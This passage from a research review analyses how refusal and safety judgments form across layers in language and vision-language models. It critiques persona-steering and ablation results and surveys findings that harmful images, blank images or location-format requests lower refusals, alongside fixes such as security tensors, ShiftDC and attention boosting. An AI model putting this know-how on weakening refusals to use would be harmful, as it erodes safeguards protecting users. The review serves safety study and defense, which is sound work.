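| 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that persona acts on refusal at around layers 20 to 22. However, they had added the vector at layer 20. If $\hat v$ is its direction at length one and $\alpha$ the size of the push, deleting the direction at the same layer gives

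$$(h+\alpha\hat v)-\big((h+\alpha\hat v)\cdot\hat v\big)\hat v = h-(h\cdot\hat v)\hat v.$$

Deleting the vector at layer 20 removes the injected push $\alpha$, however large, so refusal should return even if persona has no special role at that depth. Deletion at layer 18 comes before the injection and leaves it intact. By layer 24, the layers in between have already responded to the vector, so deleting it there should help less. Injecting the vector at layer 10 or layer 25 could have produced much the same table, shifted to earlier or later layers.

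The control does not address this problem. Deleting a random direction at layer 22 left refusals at 1.6% in Llama, but a random direction is nearly orthogonal to the injected vector, so deleting it removes almost none of that vector. A better test would inject the vector at several depths and check whether the layers where deletion works shift with it. Another would create the compliant persona with a prompt instead of an injected vector, then delete the persona direction.

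Adding the refusal direction back provides some separate evidence. In Llama, this restored refusals to 43% at layer 22 but to only 3% at layer 14. However, Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding the direction early may introduce a separate failure. Llama Guard rated 98% of the layer 14 replies unsafe, while a second judge found almost no harmful information in them.

Another problem is that the instructions used to build the persona mentioned refusal. The model was told not to replace answers with refusals on the compliant side, and to deflect or refuse on the other. The resulting vector probably contains information about refusing, even though its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Personas that differ in warmth or profession, with no instructions about refusing, would better test whether persona itself controls refusal.

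## Images in vision-language models

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so the harm in a request can come from the picture itself or from asking for something that is dangerous only in the situation the picture shows. Developers often build these models by attaching an image-processing network to a chat model that has already learned to refuse harmful text. The chat model's layers may not process a picture of a weapon the same way they process the word.

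### From pixels to hidden states

A vision encoder, a separate network, cuts the image into small patches and turns them into vectors. A projector then converts these vectors to the length the language model uses for its tokens. The resulting visual tokens join the text tokens in one sequence, and every layer processes both kinds the same way. One image can take up to 1,280 visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL 32B and up to 1,792 in InternVL3 8B, while Gemma 3 12B always uses 256. Unlike text tokens, visual tokens don't come from a fixed vocabulary, so their vectors can lie where no word's vector does.

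Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision instead keeps the image features outside the token sequence. The text tokens attend to these features through extra attention layers placed at intervals in the stack.

The image usually comes before the request, and tokens can't draw on text that comes after them, so the visual tokens hold no information about the request. If a request is dangerous only in combination with the image, the model has to detect the danger at the text tokens that follow the image.

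### Text safety layers under image input

In *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025), Li, Yao and colleagues repeated with images the comparison of prompt pairs they had used to find safety layers in text models. They compared pairs of harmless requests with pairs that mixed a harmless and a malicious request, using 100 pairs of each kind, and computed the cosine similarity of last-token hidden states in Llama 3.2 11B Vision. With text alone, the similarity scores for the two kinds of pairs began to differ at about layer 9. The gap was largest near layer 20 and then shrank. When the harm was in the image and the wording was harmless, there was no clear gap in layers 9 to 20. They conclude that the text safety layers stay inactive for harmful images.

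"Inactive" is a strong conclusion to draw from two similarity curves. Cosine similarity compares whole hidden states, so it can miss a small difference that a probe would find. The text requests were also easier to tell apart, because malicious text contains alarming words, while the image requests used harmless wording whether or not the image was harmful. Wang, Wei and colleagues had found that such words account for much of what text probes detect. But the model refused only 25% of requests with harmful images, which is consistent with the conclusion.

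*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) had already found a similar problem. An image and a text with the same meaning produced poorly matched hidden states in the layers that trigger refusal. Adding the text's hidden states to the image's made models safer, especially at those layers.

Li, Yao and colleagues tried to close the gap without changing any weights. They trained an extra input, which they call a security tensor, to make the model refuse harmful images and answer everything else as before. One version is a fixed change to the preprocessed image. The other is a block of 100 to 300 artificial tokens placed before the request. The table gives the share of requests refused:

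| Model | Requests | Unmodified | Image change | Artificial tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Harmful | 24.8% | 84.2% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Harmless | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Harmful | 19.0% | 64.5% | 65.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Harmless | 0.5% | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Harmful | 7.7% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Harmless | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.5% |

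Refusals also rose for kinds of harmful images that the training data didn't include. This depended on 400 training examples that paired harmless images with wording similar to that of the harmful requests. Without them, the tensors made Llama refuse more than 90% of those harmless requests, because phrasing was easier to learn than image content.

In Llama, both tensors changed the hidden states of harmful requests more than those of harmless ones, and the difference grew over roughly layers 9 to 20. Li, Yao and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the tensors activate the text safety layers. It is suggestive, but the training required refusals for harmful requests and unchanged answers for harmless ones, so the hidden states had to diverge somewhere before the output. A more direct test would be to delete a text refusal direction in those layers and see whether the new refusals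 disappear.

### Images can make a request look safer

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, trained a linear probe at every layer of LLaVA 1.5 7B and MiniGPT-4 7B to separate safe requests from unsafe ones. Each request with an image had a text-only twin, in which a caption replaced the image. The table gives approximate accuracy in the middle layers:

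| Probe trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text with captions | Text with captions | 90% |
| Text with images | Text with images | 65% |
| Text with captions | Text with images | 60% |

The probes in the last row, which were trained on captions, labelled about 95% of the safe image requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. Adding an image moves the hidden state towards the side where safe text lies, an effect Zou and colleagues call safety perception distortion.

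A shift can't be the whole explanation. If every image moved the hidden state by the same amount, a probe trained on image requests would learn a new cutoff and do as well as before. That probe reached only 65%, so safe and unsafe image requests were also harder to tell apart.

Zou and colleagues then compared the shift caused by images with the direction from unsafe to safe text. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the models answered and below 0.2 for those they refused. This doesn't establish that the shift caused the harmful answers. The last token's hidden state also reflects whether the model is about to answer or refuse, so a request may look safer because the model is about to answer it.

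Even a blank image moved the hidden states towards safety in these two models, but not in all models. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a blank image made some models refuse less and others refuse more. In three of its five models, the refusal signal at the last input token had moved in the same direction before the answer began. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a blank image lowered refusals of harmful requests from 90.7% to 85.2% in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and raised them from 85.6% to 95.6% in Qwen3-VL 2B.

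### Correcting the shift

To undo the distortion, Zou and colleagues have the model caption the image and then process the request a second time with the caption in its place. Let $h_{\text{img}}$ and $h_{\text{cap}}$ be the two hidden states at some layer, and $s$ the direction from unsafe to safe text. Their method, ShiftDC, replaces $h_{\text{img}}$ with

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{img}} - \frac{(h_{\text{img}}-h_{\text{cap}})\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s.$$

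If $s$ is (1, 0), the captioned request lies at (−2, 1) and the image request at (3, 5), the corrected state is (−2, 5). It has the captioned request's score along $s$ and keeps everything else from the image request, so a poor caption gives a poor correction. It also follows from the formula that harmful and harmless image requests become easier to separate, because the method replaces their scores with those of the captioned requests, which were already separate.

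On MM-SafetyBench, ShiftDC lowered the share of harmful requests that LLaVA 1.5 7B answered from 45.4% to 38.0% for generated pictures, and from 69.3% to 39.7% for images of written text. The model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, barely changed. But in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a newer model, Qwen3-VL 8B, and it worsened results on five of eight test sets. On one set, where the image and text are each harmless alone, the failure rate rose from 57% to 86%. A likely reason is that the caption of a harmless image contains little for the text safety direction to detect.

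To find a better place to intervene, Xiao and colleagues took the mean hidden state of harmful text requests that the model refused, subtracted the mean for risky image requests that it answered, and added the difference back at the same layer. In Qwen3-VL 8B, adding a direction from text caused the most refusals in layers 19 to 30, but the model also refused harmless requests. At layer 16, just before that range, the new direction raised the refusal score much more for risky requests than for harmless ones. Gemma 3 12B showed the same pattern, with the text direction causing the most refusals in layers 20 to 48 and the new direction acting selectively at layer 15.

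They then trained the selective direction further, to reduce its effect on harmless requests. On SIUO, a benchmark of requests and images that are harmless separately, unsafe answers fell from 46.7% to 19.8% in Qwen and from 68.9% to 23.4% in Gemma. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70% in Qwen and from 34% to 61% in Gemma, so the gain did not come only from refusing more. A signal taken from harmful text can evidently make these models more careful about images, which don't produce enough of that signal by themselves.

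### Text safety neurons at work on images

The neuron study gives another reason to doubt that text safety mechanisms are unaffected by images. Li, Zhang and colleagues searched ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters for neurons that cause refusals. They replaced each candidate neuron's activation with its average on harmless requests and checked whether refusals became less likely. For harmful text, they found 48 to 130 neurons per model, concentrated in a narrow band of middle layers in the models they plotted. For harmful images paired with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown, they found at most nine, in no consistent place.

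Disabling the text neurons also lowered refusals when a harmful image was paired with the neutral request, by 20 percentage points on average. This suggests that these models' refusals of harmful images depend partly on neurons also used for text. Disabling the few visual neurons raised refusals by about 5 points on average, though in some cases it lowered them. The unmodified models' refusal rates on this test ranged from 10% for GLM-4.1V 9B Thinking to 93% for Qwen3.5 9B.

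The paper also claims that text safety occupies about five directions and visual safety at least 50. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the evidence comes from deleting the directions that best separate harmful from harmless inputs. For text, at layer 12, deleting five directions lowered refusals by 5 points and deleting 100 lowered them by 7. For images, at layer 20, deleting five lowered refusals by 33 points and deleting 50 lowered them by 53. The text result is weak support for the five-direction claim, because the effect levels off while still close to zero, and deleting random directions already lowered text refusals by 1 to 3 points.

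The visual signal is also weak in video models. Across six models in *V-DEAL* (2026), harmful footage paired with a harmless question usually scored lower along a refusal direction than an explicitly harmful question did.

### Pairs that differ in one detail

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) traces how information from an image reaches the model's decision, which none of the studies above does. It uses pairs of inputs that differ in a single detail. Its benchmark, SSU-Bench, has 57 text pairs, which share a photograph and differ in one word of the request. For example, the photograph shows a railing at a cliff edge, and the user asks to stand "behind" or "beyond" it. Another 60 image pairs share the request and differ only inside one edited region of the image, such as a traffic light that is changed to red. Every image and every request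 is harmless alone, but in each pair one of the two combinations is dangerous.

A system prompt tells the models to judge the combination instead of answering the user, replying "Yes" if it is safe and "No" if it is unsafe. The researchers then compare the scores of these two words. For each image pair, they also ask a perception question, such as whether the traffic light is red.

| Model | Text pairs correct (of 57) | Image pairs correct (of 60) | Edit perceived in both images | Unsafe images judged safe | Hazard perceived in these |
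|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 43 | 28 | 51 | 24 | 19 |
| InternVL3 8B | 39 | 15 | 48 | 39 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28 | 23 | 48 | 15 | 12 |

In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image safe, it answered the perception question correctly. A habit of saying "Yes" can't explain this, because in 54 of those 61 cases the model also answered correctly for the safe image. Similarly, Xiao and colleagues read 200 failed replies from Qwen3-VL 8B and found that in 63% of them, the model had responded to the risky element without recognising the danger.

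However, a perception question, unlike the safety question, points the model to the detail that matters. Strictly, this shows only that the models could recognize the hazard when asked about it.

### Three stages and a handoff

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used activation patching on the pairs that each model judged correctly. They copied hidden states from the safe input into the run on the unsafe one. They measured recovery on the same kind of scale that Marks and Tegmark used for steering: 0 means that the patch leaves the probability of a "safe" verdict unchanged, and 1 means that it raises this probability to its level for the safe input. The positions that restored the verdict changed with depth. The ranges cover the three models:

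| Depth | Patched position | Recovery, text pairs | Recovery, image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Changed word or edited region | 0.99–1.02 (peak) | 0.34–0.57 (mean) |
| Shortly before the handoff | Text after the word or image | 0.52–0.79 (peak) | 0.59–0.94 (peak) |
| From the handoff on | Final input token | 0.91–0.96 (mean) | 0.91–0.96 (mean) |

The edited region held 4 to 6% of an image's visual tokens, and patching the same number of random visual tokens recovered at most 0.02. Patching the region recovers less than patching a changed word because the vision encoder has already spread some of the evidence to other visual tokens.

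Patching the final token had almost no effect until a particular depth and then restored nearly the whole verdict. The researchers call the first layer where its average recovery exceeds 0.5 the handoff layer. They count layers from zero:

| Model | Text pairs | Image pairs | Perception question | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 45 of 64 | 44 | 44 | 0.69–0.70 |
| InternVL3 8B | 19 of 28 | 18 | 20 | 0.64–0.71 |
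| Gemma 3 12B | 26 of 48 | 26 | 26 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 17 of 30 | 19 | not tested | 0.57–0.63 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 28 of 52 | 29 | not tested | 0.54–0.56 |

A changed word and a changed image region reach the final token at almost the same layer. On MSSBench, a benchmark whose image pairs are not small edits of each other, the information reached the final token within one layer of where it did for these changes in all three main models. The relative depth at which this happened was also similar across model sizes within a family, ranging from 0.69 to 0.72 for three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.47 to 0.54 for two sizes of Gemma 3.

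The perception column matters most for interpreting the others. Whether a traffic light is red is not a safety judgment, but the answer reaches the final token within two layers of where the safety judgments do. This suggests that the handoff layer is where these models collect the answer to any yes-or-no question about an image, rather than a layer specific to safety.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues confirmed by blocking attention that information about the image reaches the final token almost entirely through the text in between. When they stopped the final token from attending to any visual token, at least 92% of the gap between the safe and unsafe verdicts remained. When they instead stopped the text after the image from attending to the visual tokens, in a window of four to eight layers, only 24 to 56% of the gap remained.

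### One direction for words and images

The verdict direction at the handoff layer is specific to safety, although the layer's depth is not. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues computed this direction as the average difference between the final token's hidden states for safe and unsafe inputs. The directions from text pairs and image pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.92 in all three main models, about the same as directions from two random halves of the same kind of pair. Adding the image direction changed the verdicts on text pairs, and adding the text direction changed the verdicts on image pairs. The direction from the perception question was quite different, with cosine similarities of −0.03 to −0.46 to the verdict direction.

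In a task with two possible answers, a direction might represent the word "Yes" instead of safety. One test of this was to reverse the instruction so that "Yes" meant unsafe. Adding the original direction at the handoff layer still pushed Qwen and Gemma towards the safe verdict, which was now "No", in 110 of 112 pairs. Adding the same direction two to four layers later pushed them towards "Yes". InternVL3 followed the reversed instruction too poorly to be tested. The same direction can therefore represent a judgement at one layer and the word that expresses it a few layers later.

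The gap between the two verdicts also depended on this direction. Deleting it in the five layers around the handoff left at most 28% of the gap, whereas deleting the direction that the output layer uses to distinguish "Yes" from "No" left at least 98%.

### Where perceived hazards get lost

In 59 image pairs, a model judged both images safe although it could perceive the hazard. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues measured how far the unsafe image moved the hidden states at each position, compared with pairs that the model judged correctly. In the edited region, the hidden states moved as far as in the correctly judged pairs, so the visual tokens did contain the hazard. Under the safety question, little of this information reached the text after the image, where the hidden states moved only 9 to 20% as far as in the correctly judged pairs. When the model was asked the perception question instead,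 they moved 75 to 85% as far.

The remedy is to make the text attend more to the visual tokens that matter. For each visual token, the researchers computed how far it would push the following text towards "unsafe" if the text attended to it alone. They then multiplied the text's attention to the top tenth of these tokens by 32 and rescaled, in every layer up to about the handoff. If a token has 1% of the attention, its share becomes

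$$\frac{32\times 0.01}{32\times 0.01+0.99}\approx 0.24.$$

This recovered 32 of the 59 missed hazards and raised the number of correctly judged image pairs from 66 to 93 of 180. It also made the models flag 15 of 142 safe images they had previously accepted. A stricter cutoff on the unmodified verdict recovered 18 hazards and added 12 false alarms. Steering the final token at the handoff layer recovered 14, and boosting attention to all visual tokens recovered 12.

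The researchers then applied the same boost to the same tokens in the layers after that range, and it recovered only one hazard. In Qwen, the first range has 46 layers and the later one has 18, so part of the difference could come from boosting fewer layers. The ranges are closer in size in Gemma, at 27 and 21 layers, and the late boost recovered none of the 12 hazards. By that depth the final token already holds its answer, so improving the image information in the text tokens comes too late.

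Without retuning, the boost also raised the number of correctly judged MSSBench pairs in all three models. In InternVL3, the number rose from 72 to 187 of 600. But in Gemma, the number of safe images judged unsafe also rose, from 60 to 95.

### Refusing unasked and judging on request

These results seem to conflict, mostly because they come from different tasks. In Llama 3.2 11B Vision, text safety layers did not respond to harmful images, and in LLaVA 1.5, images made unsafe requests look safe. On SSU-Bench, however, text and images share a safety direction, which appears at the same layer for both.

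Li, Yao and colleagues, and Zou and colleagues, tested whether models would refuse when given harmful images. The input didn't raise the question of safety, so the models had to notice the harm unprompted. In SSU-Bench, the model must give a safety verdict. The tracing covers only pairs that the model judged correctly, so it shows how image evidence reaches the verdict only in cases where it does. When the model missed a hazard, the final token moved only 13 to 24% as far along the shared direction as in correctly judged pairs. A movement of about that size would also register as no reaction in a comparison of whole hidden states.

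Differences in depth may add to the apparent conflict. In Llama 3.2 11B Vision, explicitly harmful text had separated from harmless text by layer 9, probably in part because single words reveal the harm. In the three main SSU-Bench models, evidence of combined hazards reached the final token only at a relative depth of 0.54 to 0.70, even when the decisive difference was a word. Layers 9 to 20 of the Llama model end at about its middle, so a last-token comparison within them could miss image evidence that arrives later.

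The studies also used models of different ages, so the effects of model age and task can't be separated. LLaVA 1.5 and MiniGPT-4 date from 2023, and several newer models in the neuron study refused most harmful images even with a neutral request. Still, other work supports the idea that models hold information about harm without acting on it. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) lists several such findings, including one in which the refusal vector shrank in the middle layers when image and text conflicted.

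In an experiment that connects the two tasks, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues removed the safety instruction, let the models answer the requests normally, and steered at the handoff layer with the direction from text pairs. Steering at twice the direction's normal strength raised the share of answers that warned of a risk from 42–53% to 60–82%, while random directions left it at 46–48%. For example, when a user wanted to publish a photo for a camera listing, Qwen's normal answer praised the picture, but its steered answer objected that an identity card was visible. So the direction behind prompted verdicts can also influence unprompted answers. Testing whether models normally use it for unprompted answers would require patching the same pairs without the safety instruction.

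### Pointing instead of answering

Some vision-language models can answer with a location, given as a point or a box on the image. This is called visual grounding, and software agents and robots use it to decide where to click or what to pick up. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, made 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair used the same image and question, but one asked for an answer in words and the other for a location. For example, a user might ask which part of a room would let someone inject drugs without staff noticing.

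Averaged over five models, requiring the models to give a location reduced refusals from 63% to 19% on directly harmful requests, from 76% to 17% on questions that invite stereotypes, and from 44% to 13% on requests that would make a robot cause harm. Refusals fell in every model and domain. Telling the models to refuse dangerous requests, or giving them dummy coordinates to use as a refusal, did not eliminate the drop.

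The image is the same in both versions, so poor perception is an unlikely cause. VisionReasoner 7B's written reasoning supported refusing 64.5% of the stereotype requests, but the model still returned a location for more than 99% of them.

Shayegani and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training that teaches refusal only in text. They tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL 8B on different kinds of refusal. They trained only the language model and left the vision encoder unchanged. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused:

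| Refusals in training | Location: direct harm | Location: stereotypes | Location: robot safety | Words: direct harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 15.0% | 4.9% | 78.0% |
| Requests for words only | 1.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 86.5% |
| Requests for locations only | 94.2% | 91.7% | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| Both | 96.5% | 92.8% | 68.9% | 92.9% |

Refusals learned from requests for locations carried over to answers in words, but not the other way round. The words-only set had only 20 refusals, compared with 100 for locations, though those 20 were enough to raise refusals in words. After training on locations alone, the model refused 55% of a separate set of harmless requests that look alarming, compared with 15% before training and 25% after training on both kinds of refusal.

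The hidden states fit this account. At layer 20 of VisionReasoner, the last-token states for harmful requests for a location were close to those for harmless text prompts. When the same requests asked for an answer in words, the states extended further towards those for harmful prompts. Fine-tuning moved both sets towards the harmful prompts, and the states for location requests moved further. VisionReasoner derives from the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL 7B, where Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also place the handoff at layer 20. The requested format therefore seems to affect the refusal signal by the layer where a safety verdict would reach the final token. But Shayegani and colleagues only read these states and did not intervene on them. The two versions also end in different instructions, which would separate their hidden states somewhat even if the safety verdict were the same for both.

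## The layer that reads best and the layer that steers best

Most of the studies so far plotted either readability or the steering effect across layers, but seldom both for the same concept in the same model. Two studies from 2026 plotted both, and steering worked best at different layers in each. In a study of emotion, it worked best between about the middle of the network and three quarters of the way through. In Billa's study of factual answers, steering had no effect at the middle layer and worked only at late layers.

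### Emotion in three multimodal models

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested the common practice of steering at the layer where a probe is most accurate. The study covered five emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o 4.5, which all accept text, audio and images.

The readability curve for Qwen shows how well probes trained on audio or images recognised emotions in text. Accuracy reached about 56%, compared with 20% for guessing. The curve therefore measures how much the emotion signal is shared between types of input, and it may not peak at the same layer as the curve for a probe trained on text.

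To steer, they took the difference in means between emotional and neutral samples and removed the part along the two directions in which the samples varied most. With $v$ as the result at length one, they replaced the hidden state $h$ with

$$h + 0.12\,\lVert h\rVert\, v.$$

The push is always 12% of the hidden state's length, so the growth of the residual stream does not weaken it in later layers. The models then responded to neutral prompts, and a separate classifier estimated the probability that each reply expressed the target emotion. The steering effect is the increase in that probability. The table gives the best layers, counted from zero, with relative depth in brackets:

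| Model | Layers | Best for reading | Best for steering | Correlation of the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

The best layer for reading a concept and the best layer for steering it are seven to ten layers apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best steering layer stays in a narrow band across models, while the best reading layer can be almost anywhere.

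### The 26-fold gap

The paper's most prominent number is that steering joy in Qwen worked about 26 times better in the recommended layers than at the best layer for reading. It comes from this comparison, which used 30 prompts:

| Steered layers | Increase in joy | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 alone | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
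| 27 alone | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

The 26-fold figure divides the first row by the last, so it compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Comparing single layers gives a ratio of about seven, and the interval for layer 18 just includes zero. The sevenfold figure also means little, because its denominator is so close to zero that subtracting the effect of the random directions first would raise the ratio to more than a hundredfold.

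Wang and colleagues argue that the position of the layers matters more than their number, but the larger absolute gain in their table comes from adding layers. Moving from layer 27 to layer 18 adds 0.13, and going from one layer to four adds another 0.40. The table has no row for four late layers, which would separate the effect of position from the effect of number. They also tested 12 pairs of layers, including late ones, and the strongest were in the middle-to-late range, so position does seem to matter.

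The number of layers steered can also matter by itself. In *Stories in Space* (2026), probes did about as well at layer 9 as at any other layer. Steering at layer 9 alone changed the hidden state there, but the change disappeared within a few layers and did not affect behaviour. Steering a range of layers produced a change that lasted to the output.

A larger experiment gives better evidence for the gap in Qwen. Wang and colleagues steered each of the 28 layers separately and generated 16,800 replies. The effect was largest at layer 18 for joy (+0.194), layer 17 for anger (+0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (+0.040). It was near zero in the first six layers and the last three, so the last layer was a poor place to steer emotion even though the probes did best there.

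### How narrow the steering band is

The evidence for a band shared by all three models is weaker. In MiniCPM, steering four layers between 14 and 27 towards joy had almost no effect (+0.022, with an interval that includes zero). If steering hardly works in that model, its "best" steering layer may just reflect noise. In the other two models, the best steering layers are at relative depths of 0.48 and 0.74, and the best reading layers are at 0.81 and 1.00, so the reading layers are closer together than the steering layers.

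The distance between two peaks can also exaggerate the difference between two curves. In Qwen, probe accuracy first reached 95% of its maximum at layer 20, which was also the best layer for steering. A developer who chose the first layer with near-maximal accuracy would therefore have picked the right one. Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues had set two criteria for a gap, either of which was sufficient: a correlation below 0.30 or peaks at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second. Layers with higher probe accuracy tended to be somewhat better for steering, although the layer with the highest accuracy was not the best one.

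The relationship between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering also varies between speech models. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports a correlation of almost zero in Whisper for directions related to the speaker's sex or gender. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 9 and the benefit of steering at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64 and the peaks were at layers 13 and 12, respectively.

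### Scoring layers with the logit lens

Billa looked for a measure that would predict where steering works, using prompts with a single correct next token, such as "Paris is the capital of". A layer's score is the share of prompts for which the logit lens at that layer ranks the correct token first. The measure needs no training.

A second score allows for information in a form that the unembedding cannot use. Billa trained a small network to adjust the hidden state before applying the logit lens. The two scores together define three regimes:

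| Logit-lens score | Score after adjustment | Interpretation | Steering with a difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The answer is not represented yet | Fails |
| Low | High | The answer is present but not aligned with the output | Fails, though nonlinear methods might work |
| High | High | The answer is aligned with the output | Works |

For prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," in the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, the adjusted score was already 0.91 at layer 5. The logit-lens score stayed at zero until about layer 18 and reached 0.60 at layer 20. Between layer 5 and about layer 18, the model is in the second regime.

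The reason that alignment should matter is that the unembedding is approximately linear. If $C$ is the step from hidden state to token scores, then adding a direction $d$ gives

$$C(h+d) \approx C(h) + C(d).$$

Steering towards "Paris" should work if $C(d)$ gives "Paris" a high score. For the direction between even and odd numbers in Gemma, $C(d)$ gives more than 13,000 other tokens a higher score than "odd", and adding the direction has almost no effect. The approximation ignores the layers between the steered layer and the output, so it is most accurate for late layers.

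Billa tested the measure across concepts by building 25 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" and "Asia". In five models, a concept's highest logit-lens score at any layer predicted how far steering could raise the probability of the target answer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. An earlier comparison of less carefully matched tasks had found a correlation of only 0.18.

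Part of this success comes from concepts that score close to zero on both measures. Among concepts with a peak score above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in three models, but about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B. Each correlation was calculated from only 9 to 14 concepts.

### How trained probes did at choosing layers

Billa also compared ways to choose a layer in Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the increase in the target token's probability when steering at the layer each method chose:

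| Task | Best of all layers | Highest logit-lens score | Always the next-to-last layer | Most accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not reported |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not reported |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Choosing the layer by logit-lens score worked well, but always steering at the next-to-last layer worked nearly as well. The selection method also excluded the final layer. Without that restriction, the method selected the final layer for geography, and steering there had almost no effect.

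Trained probes did badly on sequences and geography, but not on arithmetic. Their accuracy was above 93% at every layer, which gave little basis for choosing between layers. High accuracy may also mean little for sequences, where the target answer, "November", was correct for only 10 of 433 prompts. If the probe had to separate these from the rest, as Billa's description suggests, always answering "not November" would be about 98% accurate. The result is therefore another case of saturated accuracy and doesn't show that readability is uninformative.

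A measure that doesn't saturate did much better. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, scored each example along the steering direction and measured how far apart the two classes were relative to their spread:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}},$$

where $m$ is a class's mean score and $s$ its standard deviation. With means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.65 in both classes, $d'$ is about 3.1. It keeps rising as the classes move further apart, even after a probe has reached 100% accuracy.

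The experiments covered five behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and willingness to accept correction, in three models with about 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ achieved a median of 83% of the gain available at the best layer. In free-form replies, the median was 89% when the steering direction came from hidden states averaged over the whole reply, but only 33% when it came from the reply's last token. Trying the three layers with the highest $d'$ and keeping the best raised these medians to 97%, 100% and 90% respectively.

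The search covered only layers 10 to 31, excluding the early layers where steering often fails. Hundia and colleagues also report no comparison with a random or fixed choice from the same range, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from selecting by $d'$. Still, their results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that the layers best for reading are bad for steering.

### Directions as well as layers

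Some steering failures attributed to the choice of layer may come from the choice of direction. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how much a model's output changes when its hidden state moves a small distance along a given direction, which they call the direction's capacity. Across four models and 50 concepts, difference-in-means directions had 26% more capacity than linear probe directions. Restricting probes to high-capacity directions improved steering by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, and lowered detection accuracy by only about 3%.

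A difference in means can also steer poorly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, found that the difference in means at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B separated the two classes best, but steering with it scored 0.156, while steering with the average of four probe directions scored 0.530. Comparisons of layers are therefore easier to interpret when the directions are all computed the same way, as they mostly were in the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Billa.

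### One answer or a whole reply

The emotion study and Billa's conflict partly because they steered different things and scored the results differently. Billa tried to make one token more likely. In one demonstration, steering along the direction from London to Paris had no effect at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or OLMo 2 1B, but at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma, it changed the completion of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France". This steering succeeds only if the model ranks "Paris" above every other token, and the hidden states in late layers already represent such a ranking.

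Joy affects a whole reply, and many different words can express it. Wang and colleagues also applied the steering at every token the model generated. A direction that represents joy in general can therefore work through later layers, where the model's word choices are fitted to the context. This is consistent with their explanation that steering needs both a readable concept and enough remaining layers.

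Refusal is also a disposition. Billa's experiment with Llama 3.2 1B measured the separation between harmful and harmless prompts instead of the logit-lens score. The two kinds of prompt were already 98.8% separable at the middle layer. Across the eight steered layers, separation correlated with the steering effect at 0.945, so here the layers where refusal was easier to read were also the ones where steering worked better.

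The logit-lens score can be misleading for dispositions, because a concept with a low score may still influence behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, the score was zero at every layer for prompts with the answers "dangerous" and "safe", and steering changed the answer's probability by only 0.001. But the directions that Zhao and colleagues found for harmfulness changed how chat models judged requests.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured both curves for three safety-relevant concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They read one layer at a time but steered five neighbouring layers together:

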